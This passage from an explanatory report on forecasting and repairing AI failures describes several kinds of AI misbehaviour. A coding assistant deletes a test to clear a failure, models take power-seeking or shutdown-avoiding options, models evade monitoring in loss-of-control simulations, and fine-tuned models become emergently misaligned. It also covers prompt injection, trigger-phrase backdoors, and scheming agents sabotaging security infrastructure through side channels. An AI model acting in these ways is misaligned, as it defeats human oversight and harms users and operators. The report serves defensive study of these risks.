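Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new runs. It succeeded in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. It failed when Howe designed a language in which looking at the preceding word was useful for other reasons. In this language, the precursor formed in all ten runs where Howe had made induction impossible, so all ten gave false alarms. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required early signs of copying.

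The 975-step gap also varied with the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the network. Halving the rate more than doubled the gap. A proportional rule was more reliable, with induction appearing after about 1.19 times as many steps as the precursor. Howe fixed an interval around this ratio, then tested it at a new learning rate, and all five runs fell within it.

These careful tests cover only one ability in two-layer networks. Howe found the same order of events in public models with up to a billion parameters, but could not test the timing forecasts on them. Even in the small networks, a guess of 6,525 steps for each network, based only on the range from the first 30 runs, would never have been off by more than 875. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that worry defenders. Companies also usually train a leading model only once,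 so they have no similar runs from which to learn the timing.

### Predicting rare behaviour

For rare behaviour, scale means more people using the same model rather than a larger model. Jones and colleagues use a test of at most 1,000 queries to try to predict what a model will do over tens of thousands, even if it never misbehaves in the test.

A single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time. The researchers therefore estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour, either by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer or by sampling many answers to the same query. Two queries that both produced harmless answers may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion. The first query is much more informative about what could go wrong in wider use.

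The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for every query in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

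The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

This means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the worst query's elicitation probability. Suppose p is 0.001 (10^−3) for 100 queries and 0.01 (10^−2) for 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, it will be about 1.33 for 10,000 queries and 0.89 for 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 should then have an elicitation probability of about 13%, although no query in the test exceeded 1%.

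Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, they had another model write queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For misaligned actions, they gave a model various system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys it) and multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They compared their forecasts with those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of focusing on the highest ones.

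The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that a forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| What they forecast | Extreme-tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: risk from the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
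| Misaligned actions: risk from the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts that produce the action | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude in the misuse forecasts corresponds to a factor of about 50. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Overall, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, and 86% were when the researchers used 900 queries to predict the risk for 90,000. But if 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude and the average error was 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

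The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. For worst-query misuse, 34% of the extreme-tail method's forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a smaller experiment, any answer that contained a key piece of harmful information counted, whatever its wording. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

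The largest deployment they simulated was about 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would be a millionfold increase. They expect the line to extend that far but haven't tested it. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the results don't cover new uses of a model or adaptive attackers.

The method also depends on warning signs among the less dangerous queries. It would fail on the spiked model, which has a single bad query in a million, because a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find only probabilities of zero, with no trend to extrapolate. Someone could create such a model deliberately by training it to misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase.

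### Predicting loss of control

Some feared behaviours are so dangerous that researchers need to predict them before they appear even in a small sample. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to predict loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside effective human control and people cannot easily regain it. They assume that loss of control requires a motive that conflicts with what people want, the ability to act on it and the ability to evade monitoring. They break these three factors into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, cyber capability and deception, and measure them with 29 sets of tests.

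The loss-of-control score is the product of the three factor scores, so a model that scores 0.5 on each gets 0.125. A model with no ability to evade monitoring gets zero, however capable it is. The 13 models in the study, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

The researchers then tested the models on 400 cases in contained simulations. They counted a failure only if a model completed a harmful objective and a monitoring model missed it. The models' scores correlated at 0.84 with their average failure rates. With only 13 models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and it should be wider because five of them are related models from the Qwen family. For individual combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so differences in the score accounted for about a third of the variation in failure rates.

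These results suggest that the score can help decide which models to examine first, but they are weaker evidence that it predicts real loss of control. Huang and colleagues built each scenario by combining one aspect from each of the three factors, so the simulations and the score share the same assumptions about how control would fail. Both would miss a real failure with some other cause. The scenarios also included instructions that encouraged the harmful behaviour, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in real use.

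In the study, larger models and those that reason at length tended to have higher scores, but among the most capable models, greater ability did not reliably mean greater risk. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro even though the two had similar capabilities. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in the models' tendency to evade monitoring. A forecast based only on compute or general ability would have missed this difference.

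### How past forecasts turned out

Most of these methods are too new to know how well they work outside the original experiments. Forecasts of general progress have a longer record. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Defenders who relied on the median forecast would probably have prepared too late.

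Extending measured trends has worked better in some cases. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave a horizon of 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024.

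The choice of period makes a large difference. The longer trend implies that the horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year, and the recent trend about 17-fold. Starting from GPT-5, the longer trend would have predicted a horizon of about 7 hours for the best models of February 2026, and the recent trend about 15 hours. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at about 12 hours. The recent trend was therefore closer, especially since METR corrected its method in March 2026 and lowered recent values by up to 20%.

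This way of checking the trend soon stopped working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". A lower bound cannot show whether progress has sped up, slowed down or stayed on trend. Forecasters can still extend the trend line, but they need longer tasks to test their forecasts.

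The research organisation Epoch AI avoids part of this problem by combining many benchmarks into one index, so that harder tests can measure progress once models master the easier ones. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, it estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so this rate implied a best score of about 166 in September 2026. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's new model a score of 167 in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

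That forecast is impressive, but it is another forecast of an average and doesn't show which abilities the extra points represent. It also depended on noticing that progress had sped up. Epoch estimates that the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which puts the earlier rate at about 8 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 would have given a forecast of about 154 for September 2026. That would have been 13 points too low, or almost a year's progress at the new rate.

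## Do failures of general-purpose systems differ in kind from ordinary software failures?

Forecasts will miss some failures, which will then need repair. The software firm's engineers have spent years repairing ordinary programs, and how much of that experience applies to the coding assistant depends on how its failures differ from ordinary ones. If they differ only in degree, the firm's usual methods will still work, though more slowly or less reliably. If they differ in kind, some of those methods won't apply at all, just as a mechanic can't replace the faulty part of a machine that has no separate parts.

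### What a list of past failures can show

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, argue for a difference in kind. They consider a narrow system's failure about as serious as a security breach, because people may lose money, privacy or occasionally their lives, but the defenders get another chance. After a single failure of a superintelligent system, there may be nobody left to try again. Cybersecurity therefore aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to prevent every one. They think preventing every one is impossible because every security system eventually fails. Yampolskiy (2018) makes the same argument in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*.

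The 2016 paper's evidence is a list of 16 failures between 1959 and 2016. The list includes only the first failure of each type and leaves out any that hackers caused. Ten of the 16 date from 2015 and 2016, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker describe the trend as exponential. They predict that failures will become more frequent and more serious as AI systems become more capable.

A list of failures without a count of successes can't show that systems are getting less reliable. Suppose AI systems fail 10 times in a million uses one year and 100 times in 100 million uses a few years later. The number of failures grows tenfold while the failure rate falls to a tenth. Journalists also report more AI failures when more people are interested in AI. One entry for 2016 is a game that AlphaGo, a Go program of world-champion strength, lost in a match it won 4–1.

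Yampolskiy and Spellchecker draw a general rule from the list: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." This is true of almost anything used often enough. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses will almost certainly fail within 10,000 uses, and one that fails once in a million will almost certainly fail within 10 million. The rule applies equally to both, although the second is 1,000 times as reliable as the first.

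The list also can't contain a failure that nobody survived, so it isn't evidence for or against the claim about superintelligence. That claim rests on a separate argument, in which Yampolskiy and Spellchecker expect a general system to have all the failures of narrow systems, plus new ones that arise from combining them. They add that developers could not safely find these failures by releasing a trial version, as they can with ordinary software. This may be right, but it extrapolates to a system that nobody has built.

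How serious a failure can be depends on what the system controls as well as on how general it is. One entry, a Soviet early-warning system's false report of a nuclear attack in 1983, counts against the idea that failures of narrow systems are only moderately serious. The system had a single bounded task, but the world might not have recovered if the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had not judged the alarm to be false. By contrast, a general-purpose chatbot that only helps someone write birthday cards can't do much harm.

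Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, sort a larger collection of failures in four ways:

- the consequences, from physical injury to cultural change, and whether they affect individuals, companies or communities;
- the degree of human intention, which can be accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious;
- how hard the failure would have been to prevent;
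- the stage at which it entered the product's life, from the first concept to decommissioning.

For example, they classify the overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, as physical harm to individuals caused by negligence. They trace the overdoses to design, development and operation, and consider them preventable with some difficulty. They classify the racist messages of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as accidental social harm to a community, which arose at the concept or design stage and was also preventable with some difficulty. They define an accidental failure as one that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and a reader might doubt that Tay qualifies, since it learned from strangers on Twitter. They acknowledge that such judgements are partly subjective.

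The classification's labels fit the Therac-25, which ran conventional software, as well as they fit Tay, so they give no sign of a difference in kind. But they describe what went wrong and who was responsible, not how an engineer would find and repair the fault. The table presents the usual contrast between ordinary programs and general-purpose models on five points that matter for repair, though several of its entries are oversimplified.

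| | Ordinary program | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the fault? | In lines that someone can read | Spread over billions of parameters |
| Can engineers reproduce it? | Yes, with the same input | Only some of the time |
| Does a fix stay local? | Yes | No |
| How far does the damage reach? | One task | Every task |
| Do backups fail independently? | Yes, if different people wrote them | No |

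### Two failures from report to repair

Suppose a customer complains that an invoice from 31 January is due on 31 February. An engineer enters the same date into a test copy of the billing program and gets the same result. She follows the calculation step by step until she finds a line that adds one to the month and leaves the day unchanged. She corrects it and writes a test that fails with the old line and passes with the new one. Then she finds the other parts of the program that use this calculation and runs their tests too. She can see from reading the new line that it also works for 31 March, which no customer has complained about.

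Now suppose a programmer reports that the coding assistant, when told to get rid of a test failure, deleted the test. The engineer gives the assistant the same request 50 times, and it deletes the test three times. There is no line of code to correct, but she has three options.

She can add an instruction that forbids deleting tests. If the assistant then deletes no tests in another 50 attempts, she still doesn't know whether she has solved the problem. At the old rate of 6%, 50 clean attempts would happen about 5% of the time, so the instruction has probably helped. But if it has only reduced the rate to 1%, she would see this result 61% of the time. She needs about 300 clean attempts to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and that estimate would apply only to this request in this wording.

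Her second option is to make the surrounding software reject any change that deletes a test unless a person approves it. This is an ordinary software fix whose code she can read, and it blocks unapproved deletions whatever the model produces, but the assistant might instead keep the test and remove its contents. Her third option is to ask the supplier to train the model further, which might also change how the assistant behaves on work unrelated to tests.

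The difference in reproducibility is one of degree. Ordinary programs also have intermittent faults, for instance when two processes finish in an unexpected order. A supplier that records the random numbers used to generate a model's output can usually reproduce that output, unless a fault in a chip or in the software that runs the model changed it. A model with high error-incoherence just takes more attempts to investigate.

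A more fundamental difference is where the fault lies. An engineer who finds the line of code that produces 31 February knows why the program fails and on which dates. When a general-purpose system deletes a test, she may reproduce the failure exactly and still not know which other requests would cause it.

### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley, Gary Holt and colleagues at Google, calls the problem with the third option the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle covers a model's inputs, the selection of its training data and the settings of its training procedure.

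Suppose a small model predicts which customers will pay late. It computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the number of reminders a customer has received, x₂ is how many days late the last payment was, and training sets the weights w₁ and w₂. The two inputs usually rise together, so training can split the weight between them. If the firm changes how it counts reminders for some customers and retrains the model, x₁ may become less informative and training may move weight to x₂. The scores then change even for customers whose reminder counts did not change.

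Ordinary programs have unexpected side effects too, as when the renamed database column led to zeros on 4,000 invoices. But the engineer who corrects the due date can list the parts of the program that use the calculation, even if she sometimes misses one. Nobody can make such a list for a model's weights, because training adjusts them together and each may contribute to many outputs.

The principle from Sculley and colleagues applies to any trained model, including narrow ones, so the important boundary here is between software that people write and software that they train. How general a model is determines how far the side effects can spread. If the firm retrains its complaint sorter badly, complaints will go to the wrong departments, but the sorter can still only output the name of a department. A model that can write about any subject can go wrong in far more ways.

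### Training on insecure code

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported the best-known example in 2025 and published a later version in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples) to write insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers even when the question had nothing to do with programming. It called for humanity to be wiped out, recommended violence to people who wanted money fast, and encouraged users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

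The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with programming tasks, each answered with code that had a security hole the user had not asked for and was not told about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes two control experiments from the original study. In one, the model was trained on the same requests with secure answers. In the other, it was trained on the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither model became broadly misaligned. The misalignment therefore seemed to depend on the answers looking like the work of someone who meant to harm the user, since training on code, or even on insecure code, was not enough to cause it.

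An OpenAI team (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, and more so than insecure code did. After training on wrong car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, and correct advice had none. The team also cites work by Edward Turner and others in which a model with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time.

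The size of the effect varies enormously, however. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets that were meant to cause it. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, before and after training. Their score for each behaviour is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of bad answers before training and r′ is the rate afterwards. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. If the rate rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the score is 0.5. The average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Control models that learned good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero.

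Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8-27B's network unchanged, which may explain why the model hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

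The most useful result for the software firm is that a short list of standard questions can miss changes caused by fine-tuning. On average across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies use, but the score for discrimination rose to 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The questions could easily miss similar changes if the supplier retrains the coding assistant to stop it deleting tests.

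### Why the effect spreads

Researchers disagree about the cause, and the answer affects whether anyone could predict the side effects of a repair. Wang and colleagues think a model learns many characters, or personas, from its original training text, including unpleasant ones. They think fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a persona that would give such answers, along with the rest of that persona's behaviour. To find these personas, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activity of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better.

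In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) suggests instead that fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier training in good behaviour. Giordani compared a model before that training, after it, and after further training on insecure code. The first and last versions assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer, and the middle version assigned it a much lower one. But Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.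 Erosion of safety training therefore can't be the whole explanation, although that version had still been trained to be helpful, and that training could also have eroded.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a third, less mysterious account. Li and colleagues measured the distance between the original model's internal activity on each test question and its activity on the training examples. The smaller the distance, the more malicious the model's answer to that question was after training. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. Models that were only instructed to act as an evil character showed no such pattern, which Li and colleagues take as evidence against the persona explanation.

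They also rewrote the training examples without changing their content, for instance by turning medical advice into code. Moving between the two formats reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly reports that misalignment spread easily to new topics if the task, such as tutoring, stayed the same, but much less to new tasks.

If Li and colleagues are right, engineers could estimate before training which behaviours a change is most likely to affect and test those first, which would make the side effects more like those of ordinary software. But the correlation overstates how well the method works, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions and the layer of each network that gave the best result. The method also works only for questions someone has thought to ask. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause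 unresolved, and note that researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data.

### Repairs that pass the usual tests

Emergent misalignment seemed easy to repair at first. Wang and colleagues used secure code to retrain a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, its misalignment rate was 0.1%. Retraining the misaligned model on correct health advice instead, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

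Dubiński and colleagues later found that such repairs can be less complete than they look. They tested three: mixing good examples with the bad ones, training on good examples afterwards, and presenting the bad behaviour during training as something the user had asked for. All three could remove most or all of the misalignment on standard questions, but some of it returned when the questions resembled the training data. One model was trained on recipes that were poisonous only when they contained fish. It answered ordinary questions safely, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

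After training on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25% with a standing instruction to answer in a coding format. Training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code reduced the rate in the coding format to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate for ordinary questions after the same training.

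Even one of the original controls, training on insecure code that users had asked for, produced some misalignment in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned an educational purpose. GPT-4o showed very little of this effect.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on quick repairs for another reason. Its experiments also appeared to show that a few good examples could undo the damage almost immediately, but most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the lengths matched, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is more fragile than earlier work implied. That makes it less alarming as a sign of a hidden evil character, but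 also suggests that repairs may not last.

Programmers also release incomplete repairs. The engineer might have corrected the due date for January and forgotten March. But another programmer can notice the omission by reading her correction, while the supplier of a model has to think of a question that exposes the gap.

### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection poses a different repair problem, because it may have no complete fix. An attacker puts instructions into something a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases that use the query language SQL. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, a malicious visitor can type text that the database treats as part of the command.

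SQL injection has a complete fix. Programmers can send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. New websites still have this weakness, but only where careless programmers haven't used the fix correctly.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models may never have an equivalent of parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection by keeping data separate from commands. If a user asks a model to summarise an email, the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one sequence of text, and predicts what should come next. Developers can mark where the email begins and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. This makes an attack less likely to succeed, but the software doesn't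 enforce the boundary, and the model has only learned to follow it most of the time.

The NCSC compares a model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that can be tricked into using its special powers for somebody else. It advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the system can do when that happens. For example, the software firm could stop its assistant from changing the billing database during any task that involves reading emails from strangers.

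This argument applies to current language models and doesn't rule out a future design that keeps instructions and data apart. The problem also has precedents outside software. Fraudsters have long sent false instructions to office clerks, and training has not made every clerk immune, so companies limit the damage by requiring a second signature on large payments. Software engineers, however, are used to removing this kind of weakness from a program altogether.

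### How far the damage reaches

Narrow software can cause damage worldwide. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. Its product has a bounded task, detecting attacks, and the update was a small file describing what to look for. According to the company's later analysis, the program was written to read 21 input values but received only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one.

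Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of Windows machines. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start normally, so staff had to repair them by hand.

The fault was simple. It did so much damage because the same file went to millions of machines almost at once and the program ran in the operating system's kernel, where an error can stop the whole computer. In Perrow's terms, these machines were tightly coupled to a single supplier. A company that replaces the model behind millions of coding assistants on the same day creates the same risk. Either company can reduce the risk by updating a few customers first.

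A faulty model might be harder to notice, though. Every affected computer crashed the same way, so CrowdStrike learned of the problem within minutes and could give everyone the same repair instructions. A new model might delete tests for one customer, miscalculate tax for another and work perfectly for a third. A trial with a few customers would then reveal only the failures those customers encountered.

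### Backups that fail together

One form of redundancy is a majority vote among several components. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether this works for ordinary software. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

Six of the versions made no errors in a million tests, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the tests, roughly ten times as often as if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers had made the same mistake, and different mistakes could also cause failures on the same difficult inputs. The table's entry about backups is therefore wrong for ordinary programs, since versions written by different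 people don't necessarily fail independently.

Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one public leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. That leaderboard had 71 models. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that Shashwat Goel and others also found in 2025, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy, that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

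Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who fail a question often pick the same wrong answer too. Agreement above chance therefore doesn't prove that the models share a hidden defect. But whatever its cause, the agreement is a problem for a defender who relies on a second model to catch the first one's errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken majority voting. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one. In an older test of 37 models, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that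 every model got wrong, so no voting method could have chosen the right answer to any of them.

Shared mistakes also weaken the common practice of using one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, this method overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the marker, because it counted a wrong answer as correct when both models had made the same mistake. The software firm would have this problem if it used a second model to review the coding assistant's work, even one from another supplier.

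These tests all have fixed answers, so they don't show how often two models would make the same mistake when reviewing code. But a different type of reviewer, such as a program that checks whether any tests have disappeared, should share fewer of the assistant's weaknesses than another language model would.

### Which differences are of kind

Three of the five differences are differences of degree. Ordinary programs can fail intermittently, a narrow program can do damage worldwide, and programmers working separately still make some of the same mistakes. General-purpose models can make each problem worse, but the remedies are familiar: repeated tests, gradual releases and backups that work in different ways.

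The other two, where the fault lies and whether a fix stays local, are differences in kind, at least with current methods. Nobody can read a model's parameters as rules, correct the wrong one and list what else the correction affects. Features like those Wang and colleagues found may eventually allow something similar, but so far they show which broad tendencies have become stronger, not which requests will fail. Both differences separate trained models from written programs, so they apply to the complaint sorter as well as the coding assistant. A general-purpose system also has many more behaviours that a repair might change.

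Prompt injection is another difference in kind, as long as models read instructions and data as one text. Yampolskiy argues that a failure from which nobody could recover would also differ in kind, but whether one could happen depends on how much power people give a system and how well they can limit it. Both differences make it more important to enforce limits on a system in ordinary software, where engineers can still find and correct faults.

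## Will the hardware and software underneath stay the same during rapid growth?

The network setting that keeps the software firm's coding assistant off the internet works only while the router, the operating system and the processors behave as the firm's engineers expect. A colleague could change that behavior by replacing the router, and the assistant could change it too if the firm asks it to write the new router's software.

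Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, examines the second possibility in Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* (2025). He imagines a company that uses huge numbers of AI agents for its own AI research while AI systems are improving very fast. The company depends on security-critical infrastructure, which is the hardware and software that enforce its security invariants. This includes operating-system kernels, network equipment and job schedulers, the programs that decide which task runs on which machine. Shlegeris asks whether the agents will only use this infrastructure or also rewrite it.

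In Shlegeris's optimistic case, the agents have roughly the permissions of a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind. They submit jobs to the scheduler, and the infrastructure limits each job to what it has permission to access. In the pessimistic case, they rewrite the scheduler, the kernel, the routers and the software that links the chips. These rewrites matter most if the agents are scheming (secretly working together to take power from the company), because the new code would give them many more places to create a weakness. Shlegeris considers even the optimistic case dangerous, since an agent can misuse its legitimate access.

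### Efficiency and isolation

Companies today often waste computing power to save their staff time. A researcher may repeatedly rebuild a container (a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run) because that is cheaper than tracking down a conflict between two versions of the same library. Shlegeris expects cheap AI labour to reverse this trade-off.

Shlegeris takes his figures from *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters published in 2025. In the scenario, the leading company in March 2027 has seven times as much computing power as when he wrote, and 200,000 copies of a superhuman coding model, each thinking at 30 times human speed. These copies are equivalent to 6 million human programmers, which he roughly estimates to be 10,000 times as many as the company had in June 2025. Each programmer would then have about 1/1,400 as much computing power as before.

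With computing power so scarce, the agents might share a server as different users, or even as the same user, and agree among themselves how to avoid clashes. The company would then find it much harder to enforce invariants, especially about what information passes between agents. This change would involve no new security-critical code, since the company would only have stopped using the old code that kept its workers apart.

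Sharing a machine can also leak information even when nobody sends any. If two jobs share a processor, someone running one can infer from its speed when the other is busy. Security engineers call this a side channel. Shlegeris compares it to sharing a bathroom, where you learn when your housemate showers. Assigning each person fixed hours prevents this, but then the bathroom sits empty while someone waits to use it. He thinks side channels are especially hard to prevent when jobs share memory or processors.

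One reader of the post replied that isolation often saves resources because it stops one worker's mistake from spoiling everyone else's work, and that this benefit grows with the number of workers. The reader expects most AI labour to be somewhat unreliable because companies won't want to pay for reliable labour. Shlegeris answered that the agents could get nearly all the benefit of isolation from voluntary conventions, such as naming rules that show who may write to which files. These conventions prevent accidents, but they don't stop an agent from deliberately breaking them.

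The reader doubted that the agents would follow conventions well enough. Engineers who find a bug would want to rule out interference from another job, and the reader guessed that this requires agents to follow the rules about 99.9999% of the time. Human engineers might manage between 70% and 99%, and a superhuman coding model 99.99%. If each of the 200,000 agents writes 100 files a day, they would break the rules 2,000 times a day at 99.99% and 20 times a day at 99.9999%. The reader thought the higher rate might be possible if a stronger model reviewed the work, but the review would also use computing power. The reader called all these figures complete guesses, but somebody could measure them, and the measurements would show whether a company that cares only about efficiency would still keep its agents apart.

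The same reader expected companies to become more efficient by describing more exactly what each job needs, which would also give the security team a better record of what is going on. Shlegeris agrees that finer permissions would probably improve security and that AI workers could tolerate them easily, whereas people find them tedious. He allows that the net effect could be positive. But somebody has to write the software that manages the finer permissions, so the reader's point supports Shlegeris's view that the infrastructure will change. The reader's guess that security would improve assumes that scheming agents don't sabotage the new software.

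### New hardware, faster code and rebuilding for security

New hardware needs new code. Shlegeris points to network equipment, which manufacturers have recently developed a great deal for machine learning. Some of Juniper's routers let customers program them, and in one case study the router performs all-reduce, an operation that combines results from many chips and gives every chip the total. Doing arithmetic on data takes more code than the fairly simple program needed to forward it, and the customer may write some of that code.

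Another reader objected that AI companies can't rewrite most of the lowest layers. A few suppliers dominate the market, such as Nvidia for AI chips and Broadcom for network hardware, and they have little reason to share their low-level code. AI companies can't easily switch suppliers either, because only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. This is a good reason to expect Shlegeris's optimistic case for those layers, although the reader thought the situation might change if AI companies gained more bargaining power. The suppliers could also use AI agents to rewrite the code themselves, which would leave their customers with new code they can't inspect.

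Another reason to rewrite software is to make it faster. If AI agents could make security-critical code much faster, their company would be strongly tempted to let them. The temptation depends on how much time that code takes up. If a training run spends 3% of its time in the scheduler and the kernel, eliminating that time would speed up the run by only about 3%. If it spends 30% of its time waiting for the network, eliminating the wait would speed it up by about 43%. Shlegeris doesn't know the real shares. He guesses that most gains will come from outside security-critical code, such as from better model designs, but that low-level network settings may be an exception.

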